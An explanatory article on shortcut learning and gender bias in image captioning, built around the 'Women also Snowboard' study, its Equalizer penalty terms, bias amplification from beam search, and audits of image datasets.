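# Learned proxies in machine vision: why a caption can call a woman at a computer a man

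## What the error is and what "bias" means here

*Women also Snowboard* (Hendricks, Burns and colleagues, 2018) includes a photograph of a woman at a laptop that an image-captioning model described as "A man sitting at a desk with a laptop computer." An image-captioning model is a program that takes a picture as input and outputs a sentence describing it. This one got the desk and the laptop right but the person's gender wrong. The paper overlays the photograph with a heat map, which marks the image regions that an explanation method rates as most important to a prediction. It concludes that the model got the gender wrong "presumably" because it relied on the laptop and not on the person. This explanation is tentative because the cause can't be determined from the wrong word alone, and a heat map only estimates it.

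Computer scientists call the general fault shortcut learning. A model comes to depend on something that usually accompanies the thing it is meant to recognise, and it fails when one appears without the other. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) mentions image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but fail to recognise them elsewhere.

"Wrong" also needs a definition when it is applied to the word "man" or "woman". The gender labels in the captioning study come from people who described the photographs without asking the people in them. The study's longer version, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), also titled *Women also Snowboard*, therefore treats the labels as descriptions of outward gender appearance, not of biological sex or gender identity. The caption is an error in the sense that it contradicts what people wrote after looking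 at the photograph.

### Three faults with one name

People use "bias" for at least three different faults, and the laptop photograph could illustrate any of them.

"Bias" can mean, first, that the training photographs misrepresent the world. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, call this statistical bias, a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it currently is. The captioning data may have this bias. They come from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a public set of photographs with five human-written captions each, and in the part that Burns and colleagues used, pictures of men outnumber pictures of women by roughly three to one. A model trained on few pictures of women at desks has little chance to learn what they look like there, and "man" is the safer guess whatever else the picture contains. In June 2020 Yann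 LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, gave a similar explanation for a tool that had sharpened a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a white man. As Stinson (2025) recounts in *Fuck the Algorithm*, a philosophical paper on what "algorithmic bias" means, LeCun blamed a training set of mostly white faces and said that the same system, trained on a dataset from Senegal, would make everyone look African. If this explanation is right, the remedy is a more representative sample.

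A faithful sample can still record an unjust world. If employers kept women out of desk jobs, an accurate collection of office photographs would show mostly men, and a model that learned this would have learned something true. Mitchell and colleagues call this societal bias. They give the example of crime, where even a perfect measurement would be unbiased only in the statistical sense, because crime rates reflect social structures, including how a society defines crime. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls it historical bias and defines it as a dependence on a sensitive characteristic where in principle there should be none. Applying that definition requires a view of how things ought to be, which the usual statistics do not supply. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that most measures of model bias take the recorded labels as their baseline, so they compare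 a model with the world as it is rather than as it should be.

Prejudiced labels belong near here too. Burns and colleagues noticed that caption writers specify gender even when the picture cannot confirm it, and may write "man" for a snowboarder whose gear hides any evidence. If they did the same for a figure hunched over a laptop with their back to the camera, a model that outputs "man" would be reproducing a human guess. (Mitchell and colleagues would probably file a bad label under measurement error, which they count as statistical, though they admit that their two kinds overlap.)

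The last fault can occur even when nothing is wrong with the data. Suppose every caption is correct, the proportions match the world, and nobody objects to them. Men may still appear with laptops somewhat more often than women do, as one group or the other will with almost any object. A model can then gain accuracy by treating the laptop as evidence for "man", and it will miscaption a woman whose face is in plain view. The captioning study diagnosed this fault. COCO's captions are not fully accurate, but the diagnosis does not depend on their errors.

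The laptop is a proxy for evidence of a person's gender, which the captioning model has to predict. "Proxy" can also mean a variable that stands in for something the outcome should not depend on. Stinson describes an example from 2020, when Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classrooms in alphabetical order. Hiring delays left the classes at the end of the alphabet without teachers, so pupils whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. (In US census data, 6.8% of people who identify as Asian or Pacific Islander have surnames that begin with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people.) Here, surnames stood in for race. The data were accurate in both cases. Every pupil's surname was correct, so the school boards' dataset had no errors to fix.

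Dividing bias in this way is a convenience, and official schemes divide it differently. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) distinguish systemic, statistical and human bias. Their statistical category includes both unrepresentative samples and models that cannot extrapolate beyond their training data, so it covers both the three-to-one ratio and the laptop cue. The unjust office falls under systemic bias, and the caption writer who fills in a missing fact falls under human bias. An older scheme by Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) distinguishes preexisting, technical and emergent bias. Stinson applies it to Street Bump, a phone app that reported potholes for repair and so favoured neighbourhoods where more people owned smartphones,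 and finds that the case fits all three categories about equally well.

These faults need different remedies. More photographs may fix a bad sample. If the record is unjust, someone has to decide what the model ought to reproduce. If the model has learned a proxy, such as the laptop, someone has to change which evidence it uses, and more photographs of the same kind may not help. The faults also reinforce each other. For example, a shortage of women in the sample makes the laptop a more reliable sign of "man", and so more useful for the model to learn. A single wrong caption is not enough to identify which fault produced it.

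### Why an ordinary test misses the problem

Developers train a model of this kind by giving it labelled examples and using an optimisation procedure to adjust its numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels. A model could match the labels perfectly by memorising the examples, so developers set some examples aside before training, usually at random, and score the trained model on this held-out test set. A random split gives both sets the same statistical make-up, and the test is then called in-distribution (or "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ systematically from the training data.

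An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a data set has 1,000 photographs of people at laptops, 800 of them men. If 200 photographs are held out at random for testing, about 160 will show men. The rule "laptop, therefore man" will score about 80% in both training and testing, because both sets have about the same proportion of men. On 200 new laptop photographs, half of them of women, the same rule would score 50%.

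Geirhos and colleagues turn this into a taxonomy of decision rules, where a decision rule is any mapping from inputs to outputs. They start with all the rules a model could implement and narrow the set in steps. Only some rules fit the training data, and only some of those also pass an in-distribution test. Among the rules that pass, only the intended one keeps working as its designers meant when the data change. The paper illustrates this with small images of stars and moons that a network has to tell apart. The laptop examples and the memorising rule below are added here.

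| Kind of rule | Stars and moons | Laptop photographs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | "Star" if any pixel is white | "Man" if any pixel is dark | Already in training |
| Overfitting rule | Memorise the label of each training image | Memorise the word for each training photograph | On held-out images |
| Shortcut | Go by the object's location, or count white pixels | "Man" if there is a laptop | When cue and label come apart |
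| Intended rule | Go by shape | Go by the person's visible appearance | Nowhere the designers care about |

In the training images, stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Moons were also smaller. At least three rules could therefore tell them apart: shape, number of white pixels, and location. Geirhos and colleagues trained a standard three-layer network on these images, and it did very well on new ones with the same layout. When they moved the objects, its accuracy fell to random guessing because it had learned to classify them by location.

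No in-distribution test could have exposed this, because the three rules give the same answer on every image in such a test. For the same reason, the network could not have learned from its training data which rule its makers intended. Something other than the data had to determine which rule it learned, and in this case part of it was the network's design. According to the paper, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have used the location shortcut. An out-of-distribution test is also limited, because it exposes only the cues it varies. If the stars and moons vary randomly in size but stay in their usual corners, the pixel-counting rule fails while the location rule still works.

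Location predicted the label perfectly in the toy example, but the laptop in the invented numbers predicts it only four times in five. A model that used only the laptop would therefore score lower on an ordinary test than one that used the person. The test is less helpful when a model uses both. A model might use the person when the face is large and clear, and fall back on the laptop when she is small or half turned away. It might score 95%, and that score wouldn't show what caused the errors. The test also gives full credit for right answers based on the wrong evidence. Hendricks and colleagues print an example beside the laptop picture, in which a man on a tennis court is correctly captioned as a man, but a heat map suggests the model did not rely on him for the word.

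### What makes a correlation "spurious"

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but is not what the label means, so it can fail in other data. A shortcut is a rule inside a model that scores well on test data resembling the training data but fails when the accompanying cue changes. A dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a particular model ignores. The learned proxy is the cue the shortcut uses (the laptop), and the intended feature is the evidence the designers meant the model to use (the person's appearance).

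Researchers have not agreed on a formal version of any of this. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three lines of definition in use: a shortcut is a feature that fails when the data shift, or one whose link to the label is non-causal, or one that tiny adversarial changes to the input can break. They propose a definition of their own, which compares two features by what a model does when they conflict. Applied to the laptop, it works like this. Take pairs of photographs. Let $\delta_f$ be 1 if the model outputs the same word for both and 0 if it does not, and let $\delta_Y$ be 1 if the correct words are the same and 0 if they are not. $S_{\text{laptop}}$ is the average of $\delta_f - \delta_Y$ over pairs that differ in the laptop but agree in the person's gender appearance. $S_{\text{person}}$ is the same average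 over pairs that agree in the laptop and differ in appearance. The laptop is a shortcut relative to appearance if $S_{\text{laptop}} < S_{\text{person}}$, and the size of the shortcut bias is

$$\frac{S_{\text{person}} - S_{\text{laptop}}}{2}.$$

Suppose a model outputs "man" when there is a laptop and "woman" when there isn't. It gives different words to two women when only one has a laptop, though they should get the same word, so $S_{\text{laptop}} = 0 - 1 = -1$. It gives the same word to a man and a woman who both have laptops, though they should get different words, so $S_{\text{person}} = 1 - 0 = 1$. The bias is 1, the maximum. For a model that always bases its word on the person, both averages and the bias are 0. Under this definition, the laptop is a shortcut only for a model that relies on it, which seems right.

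Compare *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on software that picks the best algorithm for a given problem. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part tells you something about the label $y$ that the core part does not, but only during training:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(training)}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(deployment)}.$$

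The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and the bar means "once you know". Taken literally, the definition excludes the stars and moons example. Shape determines the label, so location adds nothing once the shape is known, in training or afterwards, but the network still used location. The laptop would qualify only to the extent that the person's appearance doesn't determine the word, for instance when the photograph shows only a pair of hands on a keyboard and the caption writer guessed. The definition covers one real way a shortcut can help, but it misses cues that are redundant and merely easier to learn.

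Under a simpler criterion from statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, show why this criterion is of little help to someone building a predictor. The range of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing one would not change the other, so the correlation is spurious, but it is stable and anyone could use it to forecast tides. Context helps captioning models in the same way. A computer in the picture makes it more likely that the small object beside it is a mouse, as Hendricks and colleagues remark, and nobody objects to a model using that correlation.

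Bell and Wang found four grounds, which they call frames, on which researchers object to correlations they label spurious. They searched for papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, took a random 200 of the 713 results, kept the 49 that were relevant and added 16 heavily cited ones, for a total of 65.

The most intuitive criterion is relevance, meaning that a model should use only what bears on the task. A laptop has no bearing on whether the person is a woman, but the caption is supposed to mention it, so the same pixels are proper evidence for the words describing the laptop and improper evidence for the word describing the person. Bell and Wang make a similar point with a photograph of somebody holding up a fish, taken from ImageNet, a standard dataset for image classification. The label is "tench", the fish's name, and the available labels don't include "angler" or "person". The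 angler counts as irrelevant because of the list of labels, not because of anything in the picture.

Under the generalisability frame, the objection to the laptop rule is that it will fail wherever women use laptops as often as men. This objection is sound if the captioner will ever run in such a place, but it doesn't apply if the captioner only ever sees photographs with the same proportions as its training set. Bell and Wang criticise papers for rarely specifying the new conditions under which a rule must hold. No rule holds under all conditions, so requiring generalisation without limits would make every correlation spurious.

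Others use human-likeness as the standard, because a human describer would look at the person. That is mostly true, but the people who captioned COCO also wrote "man" for snowboarders they could not make out, so a perfectly human-like captioner would do the same. Bell and Wang add that much of what psychologists know about human vision comes from a narrow group of people, and that developers often want systems that do better than people.

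Whether a correlation is harmful is a separate question from whether it predicts well. A captioner that turns women at computers into men repeats a stereotype about who does that kind of work, and would do so even if the laptop were an excellent predictor of gender. Bell and Wang compare this to an image generator that draws nurses as women and chief executives as men. Most nurses are women and most chief executives of large US companies are men, so the correlations are stable, but critics could still fairly object to the pictures. By contrast, Bell and Wang doubt that much harm comes from a correlation in CelebA, a widely used set of celebrity photographs. In that set, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, and models that classify hair colour tend to pick up gender as well. Researchers treat that link as spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute.

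Relying on the laptop to infer gender is an error under all four frames, at least under ordinary assumptions about where the captioner will run. The frames lead to different verdicts on cues closer to the person, such as clothing. A dress is part of someone's visible appearance, and human describers surely use it. But it is a good guide to gender in some places and a poor one in others, and some people would object to any system that infers gender from it. Burns and colleagues allow their proposed corrected model to use clothing, including dresses, but acknowledge that this may not be appropriate for every application. Geirhos and colleagues put the intended solution "in the eye of the beholder", so someone has to decide whether a dress counts as evidence before anyone can say whether a model that relied on one took a shortcut.

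## The 2018 captioning experiment

Hendricks and colleagues measured how often an existing captioner got the gender word wrong, then retrained it with two extra penalties meant to stop it from relying on the scenery to choose that word. Their reported numbers only partly support their explanation of the error.

### How the captioner picks a word

The captioner, which Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues at Google described in *Show and Tell* (2014), joins two neural networks. The first is a convolutional network, already trained to classify images, whose last hidden layer turns a photograph into a fixed-length list of numbers. The second is a language model, a recurrent network of the LSTM (long short-term memory) type, which keeps an internal state and updates it with every word it receives. The list of numbers enters the language model once, before the first word. The model then receives a start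 marker and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The program picks a word, feeds it back in to get new probabilities, and repeats this until it picks a stop marker.

The probability of a whole caption $S$ for an image $I$ is therefore a product,

$$p(S \mid I) = \prod_{t} p(w_t \mid I, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ is the word in position $t$. Training adjusts the networks to make the human captions as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the photographs:

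$$\mathcal{L}^{CE} = -\sum_{t} \log p(w_t \mid I, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

The formula gives a gender word no more weight than any other word. A captioner can therefore do well on it while using the wrong gender word for many women, if women are a minority of the people in the pictures.

In "A man sitting at a desk with a laptop computer", only "A" comes before "man", so the laptop can have affected that word only through the numbers that summarise the image. Those numbers describe the whole picture, and nothing in the design ties the word for the person to the region where the person is. The language model may also be more likely to output "man" whatever the picture shows, because "A man" is a more common opening than "A woman" in the training captions. Hendricks and colleagues blame both the "image context" and the "learned prior", which is what the captioner would output before any evidence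 from the picture.

### When the odds outweigh the person

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a captioner can output "man" even when the visible person looks more like a woman. Suppose that men appear in three of every four laptop pictures. In one of these pictures the person is half turned away, and what remains visible is twice as common among women as among men. If the laptop and the person's appearance count as separate pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds:

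$$\frac{P(\text{woman})}{P(\text{man})} = \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{2}{1} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

That makes "man" 60% likely, so the model writes "man". If laptop pictures had shown men and women equally often, the odds would have been 2 to 1 for "woman" and the caption would have been right. A clear view of the face might favour "woman" by 50 to 1, and then the laptop would not change the caption.

Nobody programs this multiplication into a captioner, and a real network may only approximate it, but the training loss rewards it. Take all the pictures with the same visible evidence, leave gender-neutral words aside, and let $q$ be the share that show men. If the model gives "man" the probability $p$, its average loss on that word is

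$$-\,q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. A perfectly trained captioner would give "man" a probability of 60% here, and it would be correct, since 60% of such pictures in the dataset do show men. Anyone who wants the word to depend on the person alone has to object to what the loss rewards, because the calculation is sound.

A laptop can serve as a proxy for a man only if men make up a larger share of the people in laptop pictures than in the other pictures. Men outnumber women by roughly three to one in the dataset as a whole. If the ratio is the same in laptop pictures, the laptop adds no evidence that the person is a man. The study gives separate results for ten objects and settings with a marked gender imbalance, including umbrellas, kitchens and motorcycles, but not for laptops.

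### From a tendency to a rule

The example ended with a 60% probability for "man", but the program has to print one word. It could draw words at random according to their probabilities, which is called sampling. Vinyals and colleagues instead used beam search, which keeps the 20 most probable partial sentences at each step and finally prints the best one. This gives better captions, but in cases like the example it can also make the program print "man" every time rather than 60% of the time.

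In another example with invented numbers, 75 of 100 laptop pictures are of men, and nothing about the person's gender is visible in any of them. A well-trained model gives "man" a probability of 75% for each picture.

| How the program picks | Captions with "man" | Men mislabelled | Women mislabelled | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likelier word | 100 | 0 of 75 | 25 of 25 | 75 |
| Sampling (on average) | 75 | about 19 of 75 | about 19 of 25 | about 62 |

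Developers have models pick the more likely word because doing so is more accurate. But when 75% of the people are men, the model then labels 100% of them as men, and all of its errors are women labeled as men. Researchers call this "bias amplification", meaning that the outputs show a stronger association than the training data do.

Better training would not remove this effect. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, calculated how much the best possible classifier overpredicts the majority class when its evidence is weak. Their model assumes that the features follow bell curves, with a greater distance between the two classes making them easier to tell apart. When three quarters of cases belong to one class and the distance is half a standard deviation, by their formula the optimal classifier chooses the majority class about 99% of the time and misclassifies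 about 97% of minority cases. Any correction would lower its overall accuracy.

Choosing the most likely label has the same effect on records that contain no pictures. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) examines a commercial file of US voters whose race is estimated from data such as names and addresses. In North Carolina, the file labelled 28.2% fewer people as African American than had registered as such. Faulty probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of that gap, and assigning everyone the most likely label accounted for the other 11.9. In Washington, DC, where African Americans are the largest group, assigning the most likely label overcounted them. Dong and colleagues also prove that the bias arises even when the probabilities are accurate, and goes away only when the model can identify everyone without error.

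Machine translation is closer to captioning, since it also produces a sentence word by word. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared sampling with beam search on translations from German into English. Where the reference translation had "she", the sampling system produced it 35% of the time and the beam-search system 4%. But to give both systems the same quality score, Roberts and colleagues cut the beam-search model's training to a third of one pass through the data, and a barely trained model may handle "she" badly for other reasons. They also translated into German with fully trained models. The most common pronoun in German is "sie", which can mean "she", "they" or "you", and beam search increased the share of pronouns they counted as female. Beam search therefore seems to favour whichever word is more frequent.

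Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, estimated how much of the amplification comes from the forced choice in a model that names the activity in a photograph and who is doing it. In the model's top answers, the link between activities and gender was on average 9.7 percentage points stronger than in the training data. When they added up the probabilities instead, which requires no choice, the link was still 3.2 points stronger. After they corrected the probabilities, 6.7 points of amplification remained in the top answers. The forced choice therefore explains most of the effect in that model, but the probabilities were exaggerated as well. Jia and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the model's probabilities became more extreme as it overfitted. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der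 Maaten and colleagues (2022) also link the strength of the effect to overconfidence, as well as to the model's accuracy, its capacity and the amount of training data.

A captioner has a way out that these systems lack, because it can write "person".

### The baseline's errors

Hendricks and colleagues took their photographs and gender labels from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), whose *Men Also Like Shopping* had measured bias amplification in other image models. A picture counts as "woman" if at least one of its five human captions contains that word and none contains "man", and vice versa. Some pictures therefore have a gender label even though most of their captions don't mention gender.

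One test set keeps the natural mix of about one woman to three men. The other has 500 pictures of women and 500 of men, drawn at random from the same collection. The baseline is the *Show and Tell* captioner, trained for a million steps on all of COCO and for another 500,000 on the pictures with gender labels. A caption counts as wrong if it uses a male word for a woman or a female word for a man. Neutral words such as "person" or "player" don't count as errors.

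On the first test set, the baseline described 34.1% of the women as men and 4.2% of the men as women. It used gender-neutral words in roughly a fifth of captions for each group. Of its captions of women that named a gender, 42% named the wrong one. The overall error rate, 12.8%, is much lower than the rate for women because women make up less than a third of the pictures.

On the balanced set the error rate rose to 19.3%, mostly because the set contained more women, not because a shortcut failed on new data. The average of the baseline's earlier error rates, 34.1% for women and 4.2% for men, is about 19.2%, so it did no worse on either gender than before. Because the images were selected at random, balancing changed the ratio of women to men but kept the links between gender and particular objects within each group. The balanced set therefore cannot reveal whether the model uses a rule based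 on laptops.

Unclear pictures explain only part of the errors. In a shorter workshop version of the study, Hendricks and colleagues tested a subset of pictures in which at least four of the five human captions mention gender, so most of the people who wrote them thought they could tell the person's gender. The baseline still correctly wrote "man" for 86.2% of the men but "woman" for only 62.8% of the women.

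#### Rebalancing the training pictures

Correcting the three-to-one ratio of men to women in the training pictures barely reduced the errors. Hendricks and colleagues repeated the pictures of women until the numbers matched, and the share of women mislabelled fell from 34.1% to 33.8%.

Hendricks and colleagues suggest that the links between gender and objects survived. Equalizing the totals doesn't balance the umbrella pictures, and no one could balance every object at once in a dataset with a large vocabulary. This is true, but it can't be the whole explanation, because showing every picture of a woman about three times as often triples the odds of "woman" in every setting, including those with umbrellas and laptops. In the worked example, it would turn 3:1 odds into even odds and correct the caption. A captioner that followed the odds should have shifted toward "woman" in every setting,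 but this one hardly changed. Perhaps the repeats taught it little, since a network that already fits a training picture gains almost nothing from seeing it again. They did not test this.

They also tried multiplying the loss on gender words by ten. The captioner then used gendered words more often. It labelled more women correctly (60.6%, up from 46.3%), but it still called 29.8% of them men, and the share of men it called women rose to 7.0%.

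#### The prior or the objects

Results for particular objects help to separate the two possible causes. In the test pictures that include a kitchen, women and men are almost equally common, at 0.95 women per man. Hendricks and colleagues report in the longer version that the baseline's captions for these pictures had 0.59 women per man. A kitchen in this dataset is little or no evidence that a person is a man, so the bias towards "man" presumably came from the prior.

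The umbrella results suggest that the captioner uses objects to choose gendered words. Of the human captions that mention a person and an umbrella, 40% use a female word, compared with 64% of the baseline's. One photograph in the paper shows a man with an umbrella whom the baseline called a woman. A general preference for "man" can't produce that error, so something in the picture must have outweighed it, probably the umbrella. This photograph is stronger evidence that the captioner uses objects than the one with the laptop, where the general preference and the supposed cue both favor "man".

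### Two added penalties

Hendricks and colleagues' corrected model, Equalizer, is the same captioner with two more terms in its loss. One applies when the person is hidden and the other when the person is visible.

Hiding the person takes a mask. COCO comes with an outline of every person in its pictures, so Hendricks and colleagues could make a mask $M$ with the value 0 on the person and 1 everywhere else. Multiplying it pixel by pixel with the image gives $I' = I \odot M$, a picture of the laptop, the desk and a person-shaped hole, which they fill with the image's average pixel value. The captioner should have no preference between "man" and "woman" here, so the Appearance Confusion Loss penalises the difference. At each position $t$ where the human caption has a gender word, it adds

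$$\mathcal{C}_t = \bigl|\, p(\text{woman} \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, I') - p(\text{man} \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, I') \,\bigr|.$$

Suppose that, given the laptop and the grey shape, the model assigns "man" a probability of 0.6 and "woman" 0.2. The penalty is the difference, 0.4. It falls to zero if both words get 0.4, or if both get zero and the model writes "person". The formula penalises a preference for either word, whether it came from the laptop or from the prior. In the worked example, this penalty imposes even starting odds, so evidence of 2 to 1 from the person would be enough. The other words in the caption keep their ordinary loss on the masked picture, so the captioner learns to name a dog or a frisbee without relying on the gender of the person beside it.

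A model could satisfy this penalty by never naming a gender. The Confident Loss works against that on the unmasked picture. When the human caption says "woman", it adds

$$\mathcal{F}^W_t = \frac{p(\text{man} \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, I)}{p(\text{woman} \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, I) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For "man" the fraction is the other way up. If the model gives "woman" 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3 for a picture of a woman, the penalty is 0.4. With the first two swapped it is 2.5. Only the ratio matters, so the model can still put most of its probability on "person", which the tenfold weighting discouraged.

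The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}^{CE} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}^{AC} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}^{Con},$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{AC}$ and $\mathcal{L}^{Con}$ are the two penalties summed over the gender words in each caption and averaged over pictures. Hendricks and colleagues chose the weights on a separate validation set and settled on $\alpha = \mu = 1$ and $\beta = 10$. They applied the penalties only to the words "man" and "woman". A trial with longer lists, including "girl", "mom", "guy" and "groom", gave similar results.

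### What the penalties changed

The table gives the conference version's results in per cent. The columns for women and men refer to the test set with the natural mix.

| Model | Women: right / wrong / neutral | Men: right / wrong / neutral | Error, natural mix | Error, balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.3 / 34.1 / 19.6 | 75.1 / 4.2 / 20.7 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| Rebalanced training pictures | 47.7 / 33.8 / 18.5 | 75.9 / 4.4 / 19.7 | 12.9 | 18.3 |
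| Tenfold weight on gender words | 60.6 / 29.8 / 9.6 | 87.8 / 7.0 / 5.2 | 13.6 | 16.3 |
| Appearance Confusion Loss only | 51.0 / 30.4 / 18.7 | 75.3 / 5.1 / 19.6 | 12.4 | 17.4 |
| Confident Loss only | 56.2 / 16.0 / 27.8 | 67.6 / 4.2 / 28.3 | 7.6 | 10.1 |
| Equalizer (both) | 57.4 / 13.0 / 29.6 | 59.0 / 4.6 / 36.4 | 7.0 | 8.1 |

Equalizer mislabelled 13.0% of women, down from 34.1%. About half of that 21-point improvement came from correct captions (11 points) and the rest from neutral ones (10 points). The share of men captioned correctly fell by 16 points, nearly all of which went to neutral words. Whether that is a loss depends on how the captions are used. "Person" is a good caption when only hands and arms are visible or when a giraffe hides the face, as in two of the paper's examples, but Equalizer sometimes wrote "person" even when the evidence of gender was clear.

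Most of the gain came from the Confident Loss, which does not involve masking out the person. On its own it cut the overall error from 12.8% to 7.6%, while the Appearance Confusion Loss alone reduced it only to 12.4%. (The longer version of the paper gives 9.6% for the Appearance Confusion Loss alone and does not explain the difference.) One likely reason is that the Confident Loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the model gives "man" 0.9 and "woman" 0.05 for a picture of a woman, the cross-entropy loss on that word is about 3 and the Confident Loss is 18. The baseline made most of its mistakes on women, so most of the added penalty would come from pictures of women. A captioner could reduce that penalty by using the person's appearance better, or by becoming more likely to write "woman" or "person" in general. The fall in errors is therefore weak evidence that Equalizer stopped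 using the scenery.

Equalizer lowered the error rate from 30% to 18% in umbrella pictures and from 28% to 18% in kitchen pictures, but raised it from 7% to 11% in baseball pictures, where most people are men. In umbrella pictures, its ratio of women to men was also further from the true ratio than the baseline's, even though it made fewer errors.

Caption quality fell slightly. On METEOR, an automatic score for how closely captions match human ones, the baseline got 25.2 and Equalizer 24.3. Hendricks and colleagues think the score may penalise neutral words where people wrote gendered ones. They checked this caution against the human captions by also treating "gender neutral" as a right answer when too few describers had mentioned gender. If a single mention out of five was enough to make a picture "man" or "woman", Equalizer did worse than the other models. Once they required three mentions,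 a majority, it did best. (A later test by Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, confirmed the drop in gender errors but found that the rest of Equalizer's captions gave the person's gender away more than the baseline's did.)

The most direct test of the surroundings' influence covers the person with a grey shape at test time too. Ideally the captioner would then write "man" and "woman" equally often. With only the Confident Loss, it used male words 3.45 times as often as female ones, and the models with neither penalty had even higher ratios. The Appearance Confusion Loss alone lowered the ratio to 2.87, and the full Equalizer, though trained against this preference, still had a ratio of 1.98. Some of the remaining preference may be legitimate, because an outline can show a skirt or broad shoulders and the test pictures contain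 more men. The test can't separate the effects of the outline, the objects and the prior, but it shows that a preference for "man" remains when the face, hair and clothing are hidden. It also shows that the Appearance Confusion Loss works as intended, which the error rates barely show.

### Where the heat maps peaked

Hendricks and colleagues wanted Equalizer to be "right for the right reasons", and they tested this with the pointing game. For each picture, they made a heat map for the word "man" or "woman" and found its highest point. They counted a hit if that point lay inside the person's outline.

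Two methods produced the maps. Grad-CAM works from inside the image network and gives an $8 \times 8$ grid of weights showing which regions contributed most to a word. The other method covers the picture one square at a time, on a $10 \times 10$ grid, and records how far the word's probability drops. The table gives the hit rates on the balanced set in per cent. "Random" is a point chosen by chance.

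| Model | Grad-CAM | Covering squares |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.0 | 21.3 |
| Baseline | 37.0 | 42.8 |
| Rebalanced training pictures | 35.8 | 45.3 |
| Tenfold weight on gender words | 39.9 | 49.8 |
| Appearance Confusion Loss only | 40.4 | 47.8 |
| Confident Loss only | 43.8 | 51.1 |
| Equalizer | 47.5 | 53.7 |

Equalizer scores highest under both methods, and the baseline scores well below it. But even Equalizer's maps peak on the person only about half the time. The baseline's Grad-CAM maps miss the person in 63% of the pictures, while its captions give the wrong gender in only 19%. Many of its correct captions must therefore go with a peak somewhere else, as with the tennis player, so a misplaced peak is a poor predictor of a wrong word.

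When the peak missed the person, it fell more often on umbrellas, benches and suitcases for women, and on trucks, couches and pizzas for men. Among pictures containing a given object, the share in which the map peaked on that object differed between the genders by an average of 0.12. Equalizer reduced this difference to 0.08.

Hendricks and colleagues say that these results "quantitatively confirm" their hypothesis that many errors come from the wrong visual evidence, but the results support a weaker claim. To calculate the hit rates, they gave every model the correct human caption and mapped the gender word in it, so the maps are for the correct word even where the model would have written the wrong one. They add that maps for the models' own captions show the same trends. However, they don't compare hit rates between pictures that the baseline got right and pictures that it got wrong, which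 could link the misplaced peaks to the errors. Their interpretation also assumes that a heat map shows what a network used, which later researchers have disputed.

The researchers are more careful about the woman at the computer, where they write "presumably". Covering one square of the image at a time comes close to directly testing whether the laptop misled the baseline, but a laptop that spans several squares could still affect the caption when any one of them is hidden. The researchers report no trial in which they removed the whole laptop, left the woman in place and checked whether "man" became "woman".

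## Audits of image datasets

The proxy explanation requires a link between laptops and men in the training pictures. Researchers can look for such links without running a captioner, by counting the labels in a dataset or by training a separate classifier and seeing what it can predict.

### Telling datasets apart

An early audit, *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011), tested whether a program could tell which dataset a photograph came from. If the datasets were all fair samples of the visual world, their pictures would be interchangeable and the program could only guess. Torralba and Efros trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted measurements of an image, on 1,000 pictures from each of twelve well-known datasets. It named the right dataset for 39% of new pictures, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy kept improving with more training pictures.

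It is partly unsurprising that a classifier can tell the datasets apart, since some have more city streets and others more countryside or single objects. A second test therefore used only cropped images of cars from five datasets. The classifier identified the correct dataset 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Cars in Caltech-101 were usually shown from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often blocked the view of the cars in LabelMe.

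Classifiers trained on one dataset did much worse on others. When the task was to find pictures that contain a car, the average score was 53.4% if the training and test pictures came from the same dataset and 27.5% if they did not. The score is average precision, which is high when the pictures a classifier ranks first contain cars. Torralba and Efros suspect four causes: which pictures the collectors selected, how photographers frame objects, how labellers name them, and which pictures serve as examples without the object. As an example of the last cause, if hardly any of the pictures without cars show a road, a classifier can identify the pictures with cars by detecting roads.

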